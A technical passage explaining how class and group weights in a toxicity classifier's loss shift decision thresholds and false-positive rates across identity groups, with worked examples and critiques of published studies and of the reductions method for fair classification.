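The ratio does not always grow. If the 60 highest-scoring background comments were split evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, the same weight would reduce the ratio from 5.7 to 4.1. The change depends on how many harmless comments in each group score between the old and new thresholds, and how many score above the new one. A developer can count these on held-out data before retraining.

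In this example, every weight between 1.5 and 9 leads to the same decisions, so a rough estimate of the harms would be enough. Above 9, the classifier flags nothing, so it is useless, but it still satisfies equalised odds because both groups have an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%.

### Recovering the probabilities

Scores from a weighted model are no longer calibrated. In the example, 25.2% of the comments that mention the identity are toxic, but their average score at w = 3 is only 0.156. Anyone who reads the scores as probabilities, such as a moderator deciding which comments to check first or a researcher measuring how toxic a forum is, will underestimate the toxicity. Solving the earlier formula for h reverses the distortion:

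h = wq / (1 − q + wq)

With w = 3, a score of 0.75 becomes 2.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.9, the original probability. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) proposed a correction for this problem and tested it on a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays.

After the correction, the system must flag values above w / (1 + w), or 0.75 here. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 would cancel the weight's effect. The formula assumes that training reached the minimum of the weighted loss. It removes only the distortion that the weight introduced, so any overconfidence the network has for other reasons will remain.

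### When a weight differs from a moved threshold

If weighting only moves the threshold, a developer could train the model normally and flag scores above 0.75. Elkan recommended this for decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, after finding that changing the balance of the training data had little effect on them. If the costs change, the developer can adjust the threshold without retraining the model.

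Moving the threshold and weighting the loss can give different results if the model is too simple to represent the true probabilities. A linear model with two features separates harmless from toxic comments with a straight line. Suppose the best line for flagging comments at 50% probability has a different slope from the best line at 75%. Moving the threshold of a trained model shifts its line without changing the slope. Training with a weight can change the slope too, so a uniform weight may change how a simple model ranks the comments.

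Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) proved in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that, with unlimited data, moving the threshold gives the lowest possible cost if the model can represent the true probabilities. They also built an example in which the model cannot do this, and the best lines for the two most extreme cost ratios are at right angles. On data from 1,000 German loan applicants, a weighted linear model earned the bank an average of 19.8 marks per applicant, compared with 3.0 for a moved threshold. The standard errors were about 15 and 18 marks, so the averages alone are weak evidence, but a test that compared the methods applicant by applicant favoured the weighted model.

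Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, found a clearer advantage for cost-sensitive training. They trained linear models on samples of 500 from a German credit data set, with one type of error costing five times as much as the other. Averaged over 100 runs, the cost was 0.796 for ordinary log loss, 0.685 for log loss with a tuned threshold and 0.627 for weighted log loss. The advantage shrank with a four-layer network. They also proved that weighted log loss does not always find the best line, even when the model can represent it.

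With finite data, either method can perform better. Dmochowski and colleagues warn that if the heavily weighted examples are few, the model effectively learns from a much smaller data set and may overfit. This is less of a concern when the weight falls on harmless comments, because they are so common. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, 1,000 comments of which 80 are toxic count as about 965 when the harmless ones have a weight of w = 3. If the toxic comments had a weight of 20 instead, the same 1,000 comments would count as about 193.

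Extreme weights can also make a deep network learn less. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of making one class, such as pneumonia, count 99 times as much as the others. They either trained an image classifier on the weighted loss, or trained it normally and then adjusted its outputs with a multi-class version of the formula for q. For pneumonia, the average weighted loss on test images was 0.805 for the model trained on the weighted loss and 0.749 for the adjusted model (lower is better). The adjusted model also had the lower average loss in the six other comparisons, by 1% to 27%. Its final decisions were equally good or slightly better.

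They attribute this to a heavy weight reducing the incentive to tell cases apart. With w = 99 on harmless comments, the ideal score is 0.001 for a comment that is 10% likely to be toxic and 0.08 for one that is 90% likely. A model that confused the two would incur only a small penalty relative to the size of the weights. With w = 3, the ideal scores are 0.04 and 0.75, so most of the incentive remains. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about mild weights. They also used images with several classes instead of text with two.

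For a large text classifier, the better default is to train without a uniform weight and move the threshold. If other people's software uses a threshold of 0.5, the developer can convert the scores with the formula for q. A weight is worth trying when the model is small. Moving the threshold requires calibrated scores, and *Cut your Losses with Squentropy (2023)* notes that networks trained with log loss tend to be overconfident. The developer can instead try many thresholds on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, as Ling and Sheng describe. This needs only a good ranking. None of these methods corrects a ranking that places harmless comments about one group too high. Group weights are meant to correct that.

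### Variants of the weighted loss

Ho and Wookey's Real-World-Weight cross-entropy has two weights, one for the cost of a false positive and one for the cost of a miss. With two classes, it is mathematically equivalent to ordinary weighted log loss, and adds the rule that the weights should be real costs. Ho and Wookey tested it on images of handwritten digits. The digit to detect made up about 1% of the images, a miss cost $2,000, and a false positive cost $100. The average cost per image fell from $5.78 with ordinary log loss to $2.81, as misses fell from 45 to 16 and false positives rose from 13 to 127.

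Moving the threshold of the unweighted network reduced the cost only to $4.11, but the comparison was unfair because Ho and Wookey chose the threshold that maximised F1, which ignores the costs. They did not test the threshold that follows from their costs, which is 100 / 2,100, or about 0.05. The experiment shows that using the right costs helps, but not that putting them in the loss is better than using them to set the threshold.

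With more than two classes, their loss can penalise specific confusions, which ordinary class weights cannot do. The penalty is based on the probability that the model gives to a particular wrong class. A developer could use it to penalise labelling a profane comment as hateful more heavily than labelling it as civil. In 90 tests on digits, each penalising a different confusion, the average number of penalised errors fell from 6.7 to 2.6, while the overall error rate rose from 3.56% to 3.62%.

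Focal loss adjusts each example's weight during training according to how well the model predicts it. It multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning (2024)* treats this as a type of example weighting. With γ = 2, a harmless comment that scores 0.1 has a weight of 0.01, and one that scores 0.9 has a weight of 0.81. Focal loss is about 1,770 times as high for the second comment as for the first, compared with 22 times for ordinary log loss.

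Focal loss directs training towards the harmless identity comments that the model gets badly wrong, without requiring identity labels. But it also gives more relative weight to toxic comments with low scores and to comments that raters mislabelled. It treats the two labels alike, so in the ideal case the threshold stays at 0.5 and the loss penalises false positives no more than misses. It does pull scores towards the middle, so with γ = 2 the ideal score for a comment that is 90% likely to be toxic is about 0.69. This can improve calibration in an overconfident network, according to *Cut your Losses with Squentropy*.

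An asymmetric focal loss uses a different exponent for each label, which moves the threshold for flagging a comment. With an exponent of 0 for harmless comments and 2 for toxic ones, harmless comments keep their full weight while toxic ones count less as their scores rise. A classifier that flags scores above 0.5 would then flag comments that are more than 63% likely to be toxic. A fixed weight of about 1.7 on harmless comments would have the same effect. Swapping the exponents, which suits a developer worried about missing rare toxic comments, lowers the threshold to 37% and produces more false positives.

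## Choosing group weights in advance

A group weight in effect gives a group its own threshold. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on a group's toxic comments by a and the loss on its harmless comments by b. By the same calculation as for a uniform weight, a comment that is toxic with probability h gets the score

q = ah / (ah + b(1 − h))

which is above 0.5 when h is above b / (a + b). Only the ratio of the two weights affects the threshold. A weight of 3 on the group's harmless comments puts it at 0.75, and so does a weight of 1/3 on its toxic ones. Doubling both weights gives the group more influence on training but leaves its threshold at 0.5.

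A group weight works as intended only if the model can identify which examples belong to the group. A text classifier usually can, because the text contains a word such as "gay" or "Muslim". But a bank's model may have no access to an applicant's sex, and some comments refer to a group only indirectly. The weight then acts through whatever features the group's examples share. Suppose that a share r of the harmless comments with a certain wording mention the group, and only those comments have the weight w. The average weight on harmless comments with that wording is 1 + r(w − 1). With w = 3 and r = 0.9, the average is 2.8 and the threshold for the wording is 0.74. With r = 0.1, the average is 1.2 and the threshold is only 0.55. So the weight does little for the group's comments when their wording is more typical of background comments, and it raises the threshold for background comments that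 sound like the group's.

### The two-group example again

In the earlier example, 1,000 comments mentioned an identity and 1,000 did not. If w = 3 applies only to the harmless comments that mention the identity, their FPR falls from 9.4% to 1.3%. The background FPR stays at 2.3%, so it is now the higher of the two. The classifier now misses 64% of the toxic comments that mention the identity, up from 29%. It misses 47% of the toxic background comments. Accuracy falls from 90.2% to 88.7%.

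Comments that mention the identity get the same results as under the uniform weight, but results for background comments stay as they were without weights. The platform counts a false positive as three units of harm and a miss as one, so total harm is 289 units, compared with 379 without weights and 259 with the uniform weight. If a false positive does the same harm in both groups, these harm values alone do not justify a group weight. The justification has to be that the classifier treats the groups differently.

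A group weight can change that treatment because, unlike a uniform weight, it changes the ranking. The BPSN AUC rises from 0.79 to 0.94 because harmless comments about the identity now score below most toxic background comments. But toxic comments about the identity also score lower, so the BNSP AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.92.

No weight makes the two FPRs equal in this example, because there are only four possible scores and the identity FPR drops from 9.4% to 1.3% as w passes 1.5. Real scores are more finely spread, but a weight chosen in advance can still overshoot.

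### Tripling the loss on harmless identity comments

The best-known use of a fixed factor is the study by Vaidya and colleagues. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a comment word by word, to predict whether the comment was toxic and which of nine identities it mentioned. They expected that a network that had to recognise identities as a separate task would be less likely to confuse them with toxicity. Their loss function was

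L = Σₙ βₙ [α J(ŷₙ, yₙ) + (1 − α) Σₖ J(ŷₙᵏ, yₙᵏ)]

Here J is log loss, yₙ is the toxicity label of comment n, yₙᵏ is its label for identity k, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The weight βₙ is 3 for harmless comments that mention an identity and 1 for all others. The task weight α divides the loss between toxicity and identities, and the team chose 0.6 for it after a search on validation data.

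More than three-quarters of the comments, 1.4 million in all, had no identity labels. The team trained another network on the labelled comments and used its predictions as labels for the rest. The weights of those 1.4 million comments therefore presumably depended on the network's predictions of which identity groups they mentioned.

The table compares the result with the best ordinary network and with a network that predicted five types of toxicity, such as threats and insults, instead of identities. The bias score is the power mean of the nine subgroup AUCs.

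| Network | Bias score | Overall AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity and identities, with weight | 0.9407 | 0.9709 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity only (best bias score) | 0.9325 | 0.9697 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Toxicity and its types | 0.9317 | 0.9693 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, or one minus the FNR. Vaidya and colleagues also report that the BPSN AUC rose by about 5–7% for comments that mention gay, Muslim, Jewish or Black people. On short template sentences about six identities, the network never scored a harmless sentence above 0.40 or a toxic one below 0.80.

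These results are good, but they are not evidence that the weight works, because the team did not train a network with the weight and no identity task, or one with the identity task and no weight. They also do not say whether the network in the last row used the weight. The recall figures suggest that something else caused much of the gain. Extra weight on harmless comments raises the threshold for flagging, so by itself it should reduce recall, yet recall rose by six percentage points. The identity task, or the extra information in the identity labels, is a more likely cause.

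Besides penalising false positives, the weight triples the identity-task loss for harmless comments that mention an identity, because βₙ stands outside the brackets. The identity task's nine terms each have a coefficient of 0.4, for a total of 3.6, compared with 0.6 for toxicity. Any benefit from the weight might therefore have come from training the network more heavily to recognise identities.

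The bias score is also a poor measure of false positives against a group, because a subgroup AUC stays high when the model scores all of the group's comments too high. The BPSN AUC is more relevant, but the paper doesn't report an FPR for any group. The overall FPR, calculated from the precision, the recall and the 8% base rate, is about 0.70% for the weighted network and 0.88% for the best ordinary one, so the weighted network wrongly flags about a fifth fewer harmless comments overall.

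Vaidya and colleagues argue that a gain of 0.8% in the bias score matters because about 14.44% of the 191,671 identity comments, or 27,677, are non-toxic. Their own table gives the non-toxic share as 85.56%, so the real number is about 164,000. *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection* (2021) lists toxic shares for five of the groups that are consistent with the table. The error understates how many harmless comments could be wrongly flagged, but it does not affect the measured results.

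Another weakness is that the factor is the same for every identity. Comments about Christians are less toxic than average and comments about Black people are far more toxic than average, but the factor puts the threshold at 0.75 for both. A developer can instead calculate a different weight for each group from the training data.

### Weights that cancel the link between group and label

In 2012 the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a weight for each combination of group g and label y:

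weight = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if toxicity were unrelated to the group, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Toxic comments about gay people are more common than they would be if the two were unrelated, so each gets a weight below 1. The table applies the rule to Civil Comments, using an overall toxic share of 8% and the group shares from Vaidya and colleagues.

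| Group mentioned | Weight, toxic | Weight, harmless | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.41 | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Muslim | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| Female | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| Christian | 1.43 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

For most groups, the rule works mainly by reducing the loss on toxic comments. But it lowers the threshold for comments about Christians, so it should increase false positives on those comments.

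A comment's odds of being toxic are the odds for its group multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the rest of its text is in the group's toxic comments as in the group's harmless ones. An unweighted classifier flags a comment about Black people when this ratio is above about 4, but a comment about Christians only when it is above about 17. With Kamiran and Calders' weights, the ratio must be above 11.5 for every group, because the whole data set has 11.5 harmless comments per toxic one, so mentioning a group no longer counts for or against a comment. The FPRs become equal only if harmless comments exceed this ratio equally often in every group, which isn't guaranteed.

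The overall and group shares of toxic comments must come from the same set of comments. According to the counts in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2020), 11.4% of the comments with identity labels are toxic, compared with 8% of the whole data set. With the 11.4% rate and the higher group shares from *WILDS*, the thresholds are 0.78 for comments about Black people and 0.45 for comments about Christians. A developer who combined the *WILDS* shares with the 8% rate would get 0.54 for comments about Christians and correct in the wrong direction.

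The rule does not include an extra penalty for false positives, but a developer can add one by multiplying every harmless comment's weight by w. With w = 3, the thresholds in the table rise from 0.74 to 0.89 for comments about Black people and from 0.41 to 0.67 for those about Christians. This keeps the judgement about how much harm a false positive does separate from the correction for the group.

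### The same weights from a model of biased sampling

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) derive essentially the same formula differently in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*. They imagine an ideal collection of texts in which toxicity is unrelated to identity, and treat the real data as a biased sample from it. They assume that a text's chance of entering the sample depends only on its label and the identities it mentions, that this chance is never zero, and that the sampling does not change how common each identity is.

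Let Q stand for probabilities in the ideal collection, P for those in the real data, z for the identities mentioned, and S = 1 for a text that enters the sample. By Bayes' theorem,

P(y | z) = Q(S = 1 | y, z) Q(y) / Q(S = 1)

and therefore

Q(y) / P(y | z) = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, z)

The right-hand side is large for texts that were unlikely to enter the sample. Weighting each text by this value makes the average loss on the real data equal the average loss on the ideal collection. Zhang and colleagues set Q(y) to the overall share of each label, which turns the left-hand side into Kamiran and Calders' weight. Of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay", 57.4% are toxic, compared with 9.6% of all the comments. If z were just this word, the weights would be 0.17 for toxic comments containing it and 2.12 for harmless ones, and the threshold would be 0.93.

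For the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data, z also included comment length, and many comments mention several identities, so there were too many combinations to estimate P(y | z) by counting. The team instead used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. For each comment, they used a forest that had not trained on it.

They then trained neural networks with and without the weights. The table gives the summed gaps in error rates (FPED and FNED) on template sentences and the AUC on ordinary test data. The templates cover 50 identity terms for the Wikipedia and Civil Comments networks, and the two sexes for the network trained on sexist tweets.

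| Training data | FPED | FNED | AUC, ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 7.41 → 4.80 | 3.67 → 2.49 | 0.960 → 0.956 |
| Civil Comments | 3.09 → 0.09 | 3.32 → 2.54 | 0.928 → 0.922 |
| Sexist tweets | 0.147 → 0.057 | 0.204 → 0.086 | 0.920 → 0.897 |

On the Wikipedia data, the weights reduced the false-positive gaps more than Dixon and colleagues had by adding harmless passages, which brought the FPED down to 5.29. This supports using weights where new text is expensive. The fall in FNED on Civil Comments was not statistically significant.

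Much of the almost perfect-looking result for Civil Comments comes from the network flagging hardly any harmless templates. The overall FPR on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. If each of the 50 terms appears in equally many harmless sentences, the FPED can be at most about twice the sum of the terms' FPRs, so its upper limit fell from about 3.4 to about 0.1. The measured values are close to the limit both before and after, so as far as the rounded figures show, the few remaining errors are still concentrated on a few terms. Unlike a uniform weight, the group weights did not cause more misses on the templates, where the overall FNR fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.1%.

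The templates are also a favourable test because they give every identity the same share of toxic sentences, which is the ideal world that the weights assume. On ordinary data, the AUC fell in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the network no longer using a pattern that is still present in the test data.

Whether a developer should use these weights depends on why the data link the group with toxicity. If the collection method gathered too few harmless comments about gay people, the weights correct a sampling error. If people on the platform direct more abuse at gay people, the link will still be there when the classifier is in use, and ignoring it means missing more of that abuse. It is still reasonable to argue that a moderator should judge a comment by what it expresses and not by how others talk about the same group, but the statistical derivation does not establish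 that principle.

A low FPR reveals little about these drawbacks, as a more recent result shows. Hasan's *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts* (2026) used sample weights on the Civil Comments data to cut the FPR for Muslim-related content from 2.73% to 0.15%. The abstract describes this as parity but gives no recall or FNR. In the two-group example, a weight that cut the identity FPR by a factor of seven more than doubled the misses, and Hasan's cut is by a factor of 18. Before the change, the FPR for Muslim-related content was ten times the comparison rate, so the comparison rate was about 0.27%. Unless that rate also fell, the gap has reversed.

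### Weights inverse to the size of each cell

Another common rule divides the data into cells by group and label and weights each example by one over the size of its cell. Every cell then has the same total weight. This rule has the opposite effect on most false positives from Kamiran and Calders' rule, although the two sound similar.

For a group of n comments with a toxic share of h, the weights are a = 1/(nh) and b = 1/(n(1 − h)). The group's threshold is

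b / (a + b) = h

so it equals the group's own base rate. On Civil Comments, a classifier with these weights would flag comments about Black people that are more than 20% likely to be toxic, and comments about Christians that are more than 6% likely to be. Kamiran and Calders' thresholds follow if every harmless weight is 11.5 times as large. The two rules make the same correction between groups, but the inverse-size rule also treats a miss as 11.5 times as bad as a false positive.

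The next table applies all the rules to the two-group example, where 25.2% of comments that mention the identity and 7.3% of background comments are toxic. Each pair of figures gives the value for identity comments first.

| Rule | Thresholds | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.50 / 0.50 | 9.4% / 2.3% | 29% / 47% | 90.2% |
| w = 3, identity only | 0.75 / 0.50 | 1.3% / 2.3% | 64% / 47% | 88.7% |
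| Kamiran and Calders | 0.63 / 0.29 | 1.3% / 4.9% | 64% / 25% | 88.3% |
| Inverse cell size | 0.25 / 0.07 | 21.4% / 4.9% | 5% / 25% | 88.3% |

Kamiran and Calders' rule overcorrects here and wrongly flags background comments almost four times as often as comments that mention the identity. The inverse-size rule wrongly flags more than a fifth of the harmless comments that mention the identity, but misses very little abuse. The two rules have the same accuracy, so accuracy can't be used to choose between them.

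Reichert and colleagues tested the sampling version of the inverse-size rule. Their training set had 50,000 comments in each of four categories: toxic or harmless, with or without a mention of any identity. To build it, they repeated some comments, left others out, and added machine-written paraphrases of their own templates. In their best network, the FPR rose from 3% to 11% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. In another network, the two rates rose from 4% to 24% and from 2% to 20%. But the networks missed fewer toxic comments.

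Reichert and colleagues base their conclusion that the bias fell on the ratio between the two FPRs, which shrank from about 3 to about 1.8 in the best network. But harmless comments about identities were misclassified more often than before, and the gap between their FPR and that of other comments grew from two percentage points to five. A developer concerned about false positives should use this rule only with an extra weight on harmless comments.

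The team also ran its best network on 1,984 tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned an identity, and assumed that all of them were harmless. The network flagged 6.9% of the tweets, while Perspective flagged 10.3%. The network's errors included Ramadan greetings and a tweet about the Transgender Day of Visibility. Most identity comments in the training data concerned gender or race, and the four cells did not correct for the shortage of comments about religion or sexuality.

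Separate cells for each religion and sexuality would address that shortage, but under the inverse-size rule, a few mislabelled comments in a small cell could have a large effect. About 790 of the labelled Civil Comments are toxic and mention Jewish people, while some 167,000 are harmless and mention no identity. Each comment in the smaller cell would weigh about 210 times as much as each one in the larger. Kamiran and Calders' rule gives the same toxic comments a weight of only 0.78, because it is not designed to make small groups count as much as large ones.

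*Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) argues more generally against weights set by a rule of thumb. Such weights may be correct on average, but with a limited sample they tend to weight certain observations too heavily, and other weights would usually give a better model. The choice of groups may matter as much as the formula. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues suggest that this choice is a key reason why no method of reducing bias works consistently, and they tested this by varying the subgroups on several image and text tasks.

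### The Jigsaw competition and Detoxify

The 2019 Jigsaw competition gave thousands of teams a reason to try group weights, and the open-source classifier Detoxify still uses one of the designs. Unitary explains in *How well can we detoxify comments online?* that it modelled the loss of Detoxify's "unbiased" version on the second-placed entry. The loss combines toxicity prediction with identity prediction, as in the work of Vaidya and colleagues, and gives a comment's toxicity label more weight if the comment has identity labels. The article does not give the size of that weight.

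As described, the extra weight applies equally to toxic and harmless comments that mention an identity, so a equals b and the threshold stays at 0.5. This penalises all errors on identity comments more heavily, but does not penalise false positives more than false negatives. The weighting suits the competition's scoring, because a comment that mentions a given group counts towards three of the four AUCs, whether it is toxic or harmless, while any other comment counts towards two.

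It is hard to tell how much the weighting helped. The model card for Unitary's *Detoxify* gives a competition score of 0.936, compared with 0.947 for the winning entry, which combined several models. Morzhov's *Avoiding Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification with Neural Networks* reports 0.944 for each of two single networks based on BERT, a language model from Google, and describes no group weights. A network can therefore score well without group weights, though the weights may not have lowered Detoxify's score, since differences in text cleaning and training could explain a gap this small.

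Group weights also don't correct false positives that have other causes. In Unitary's example, "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" gets a toxicity score of 99.7%, which falls to 0.05% without the word "stupid". The sentence mentions no identity, so weights tied to identity groups would not correct its score.

Some methods weight training examples by their wording instead of by group. In *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020) gave less weight to training tweets whose word sequences were strongly associated with one label. They wanted to help people who write in African-American English, whose tweets their classifiers labelled as hateful or offensive more often than tweets in Standard American English. Reweighting narrowed this gap considerably. The method needs no identity labels for training, and it can cover expressions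 missing from lists of identity terms.

### Weights based on a first model's scores

The rules so far use only the labels in the data, so they can apply a correction to a group that the model already treats well. Fair Data Reweighting first trains a model, then measures which groups it scores wrongly. Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, used it on classifiers that screen a language model's prompts and responses. They could not retrain the large classifiers, so they trained a random forest on the scores of three existing classifiers, including Detoxify, and weighted the forest's training data.

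For harmless texts, the method takes the first forest's average score for each group, Lᵢ, and draws N extra training examples with replacement. The share of them that comes from group i is

pᵢ = exp(βLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βLⱼ)

The method adds the extra examples to the original data with a weight of λ. If group i has nᵢ harmless texts, each has an average weight of 1 + λNpᵢ/nᵢ. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the βₙ of Vaidya and colleagues, controls how strongly the method favours the worst-off groups. Suppose harmless texts about one group score 0.30 on average and those about another score 0.10. With β = 1, 55% of the extra examples come from the higher-scoring group, and with β = 10, 88% do. The method treats harmful texts the same way but uses one minus the average score, so it can also correct for missed abuse.

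The second forest gave much more consistent scores to texts that differed only in the group they named. For hate, the variance between such texts fell by 66%. On the original test set, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, fell by 1.8%. However, only the second forest trained on extra copies of the texts with the groups swapped, so the comparison, like that of Vaidya and colleagues, does not isolate the effect of the weights.

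Sturman and colleagues ran a more informative experiment with λ, changing the weight on the extra harmless examples and keeping everything else the same. At a weight of 1, the variance between harmless texts fell by 30%. At 0.1 it rose by 388%, and at 0.01 by more than 2,000%. This is probably because the extra harmful examples kept their weight throughout. With little weight on the extra harmless examples to balance them, the forest would have learned to associate the groups with harm, as b / (a + b) predicts when a is much larger than b. A developer who adds weight to a group's harmful texts, perhaps to protect it from abuse, can therefore recreate the original bias unless the harmless texts get enough weight too.

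Sturman and colleagues calculated their group averages only once, from the first forest. Those averages describe the first forest's errors, and the retrained forest may make different ones.

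## Letting the training procedure set the weights

A weight chosen in advance moves a group's threshold by a known amount, but its effect on the group's FPR depends on how the scores are spread. The weight can therefore overshoot, as it did in the two-group example. A developer can instead set a target, such as FPRs within 2 percentage points of each other, and let the training procedure search for weights that meet it.

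### Searching for a single number

With two groups and one target, the search involves only one number, as Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, show. Written as weights on harmless examples, their rule for FPRs is

w₁ = 1 + t/p₁  and  w₂ = 1 − t/p₂

Group 1 has the higher FPR, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of all training examples that are harmless and belong to groups 1 and 2 respectively. The weight changes more for the smaller group, because each wrong flag adds more to its FPR.

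Group 1's FPR minus group 2's never rises as t grows, so the developer can find the right t by bisection. They train with a t in the middle of the range, measure the gap, and then search the upper half if the gap is above the target or the lower half if it is below. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the true probabilities, the resulting classifier has the lowest error rate of any that meets the target.

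On simulated data with 10,000 training examples, target FPR gaps of 30, 20 and 10 points produced average test gaps of 29.6, 19.9 and 9.9 points. A target of zero produced a gap of 2.0 points. Zeng and colleagues also trained neural networks on real data, this time setting targets for the difference in how often each group was flagged. On US census data, a target of 4 points produced a gap of 3.6. On COMPAS, a much smaller set of records on US criminal defendants, a target of 6 points produced an average gap of 8.7, and results varied a lot between runs. To avoid retraining from scratch, they trained each network for a quarter of the usual time and then adjusted t 15 times during the rest.

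Bisection can fail when many comments share the same score. In the two-group example, p₁ is 748/2,000 = 0.374 and p₂ is 927/2,000 = 0.464. When t reaches 0.155, the background weight falls below 0.67, the classifier starts flagging background comments scored 0.4, and the FPR gap drops from 7.1 to 4.5 points. When t reaches 0.187, the identity weight passes 1.5 and the gap jumps to −3.5 points. No value of t brings the FPRs within 2 points of each other. Zeng and colleagues prove that in such cases the best fair classifier has to make some decisions at random.

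### The reductions method

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, developed a method that handles several groups and makes this kind of random decision. It reduces a fairness problem to a series of ordinary weighted training runs. To control FPRs, the developer starts with a constrained problem:

minimise err(h)  subject to  |FPR_g(h) − FPR(h)| ≤ ε for every group g

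Here err(h) is the error rate of classifier h, and FPR(h) is its FPR over all harmless examples. If every group is within 1 point of the overall rate, no two groups are more than 2 points apart, so the target of 2 points corresponds to ε = 0.01. Equalised odds adds the same condition for the FNR.

Each absolute value stands for two conditions, that the group's FPR is not too far above the overall rate and not too far below it. The method gives each condition a multiplier, which is a price per unit of violation, and adds the priced violations to the error rate:

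L = err(h) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ − ε)

where vₖ is the group's distance above or below the overall FPR. The sum no longer has any constraints, and it splits into a cost for each example. Let λ_g be the group's "too high" multiplier minus its "too low" multiplier, Λ the sum of λ_g over all groups, p_g the share of all examples that are harmless and in group g, and p₀ the share that are harmless. A harmless example in group g then gets the weight

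w_g = 1 + λ_g/p_g − Λ/p₀

When only FPR is constrained, toxic examples keep a weight of 1. If w_g is negative, the method relabels the group's harmless examples as toxic and uses the absolute value of w_g as their weight, which raises the group's FPR.

Any learning algorithm that accepts example weights can then train a classifier. The method measures its violations and updates a running total θₖ for each condition, which starts at zero:

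θₖ ← θₖ + η(vₖ − ε)  and  λₖ = B exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(θⱼ))

The step size η sets how fast the multipliers respond, and B caps their sum. When the classifier violates a condition, that condition's multiplier rises relative to the others, so the next classifier incurs a larger penalty for violating it.

The final model keeps the classifiers from every round and picks one at random to decide each new case. Agarwal and colleagues justify this by treating training as a game in which one player chooses the classifier to minimise L and the other chooses the multipliers to maximise it. The players' average choices approach an equilibrium that solves the constrained problem.

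### Two rounds by hand

In the two-group example, we set ε = 0.01, B = 1 and η = 20. All the running totals start at zero, so the "too high" and "too low" multipliers cancel and every training example has a weight of 1. The classifier from round 1 has an FPR of 9.4% for identity comments, 2.3% for background comments and 5.4% overall. The table shows how the multipliers respond.

| Condition | Violation beyond ε (points) | New θ | New multiplier |
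|---|---|---|---|
| Identity FPR too high | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Identity FPR too low | −4.9 | −0.99 | 0.07 |
| Background FPR too high | −4.2 | −0.83 | 0.08 |
| Background FPR too low | 2.2 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

So λ_g is 0.28 for identity comments and −0.22 for background comments, and Λ is 0.06. The new weight is 1 + 0.28/0.374 − 0.06/0.8375, or about 1.67, on harmless identity comments and 0.46 on harmless background comments. The thresholds become 0.62 for identity comments and 0.32 for background comments, so the second classifier flags identity comments scored 0.9 and background comments scored 0.4 or more.

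| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, identity mentioned | 9.4% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| FPR, background | 2.3% | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Errors in 2,000 comments | 197 | 235 | 216 |

The mixture meets the target, with a gap of 1.8 points, although neither classifier does on its own. A full run would continue until neither player could gain more than a small tolerance by changing its choice. Continuing would help little here, because no mixture that satisfies the constraints makes fewer than 215 errors on average.

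The method closed part of the gap by wrongly flagging more background comments, an average of 33 instead of 21. Because err(h) counts all errors equally, it penalised these false positives no more than misses. If a false positive does three units of harm and a miss does one, the mixture's errors do 362 units of harm, compared with 289 for a fixed weight of 3 on harmless identity comments.

A developer who wants to penalise false positives should therefore replace err(h) with the cost-weighted error, which the method allows. Every harmless example then starts with a weight of 3. In this example, that uniform weight reduces the gap to 1.2 points, so the multipliers make no further correction, even though the ratio of the FPRs is 12. A developer who finds that ratio too high can constrain the ratio instead of the gap, for example by requiring that no group's FPR exceed 1.25 times the overall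 rate.

### Results and costs of the reductions method

Agarwal and colleagues tested the reductions method on four data sets, ranging from 7,918 criminal defendants to 60,420 people in a Dutch census, with sex or race as the protected trait. They used logistic regression and boosted decision trees, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. On most data sets, the method removed most of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The relative loss was largest on the Dutch census. Kamiran and Calders' fixed weights gave good accuracy for the disparity they reached, but often left a substantial disparity, which is a reason to search for weights instead of using a formula. The reductions method also generally matched or beat group-specific thresholds.

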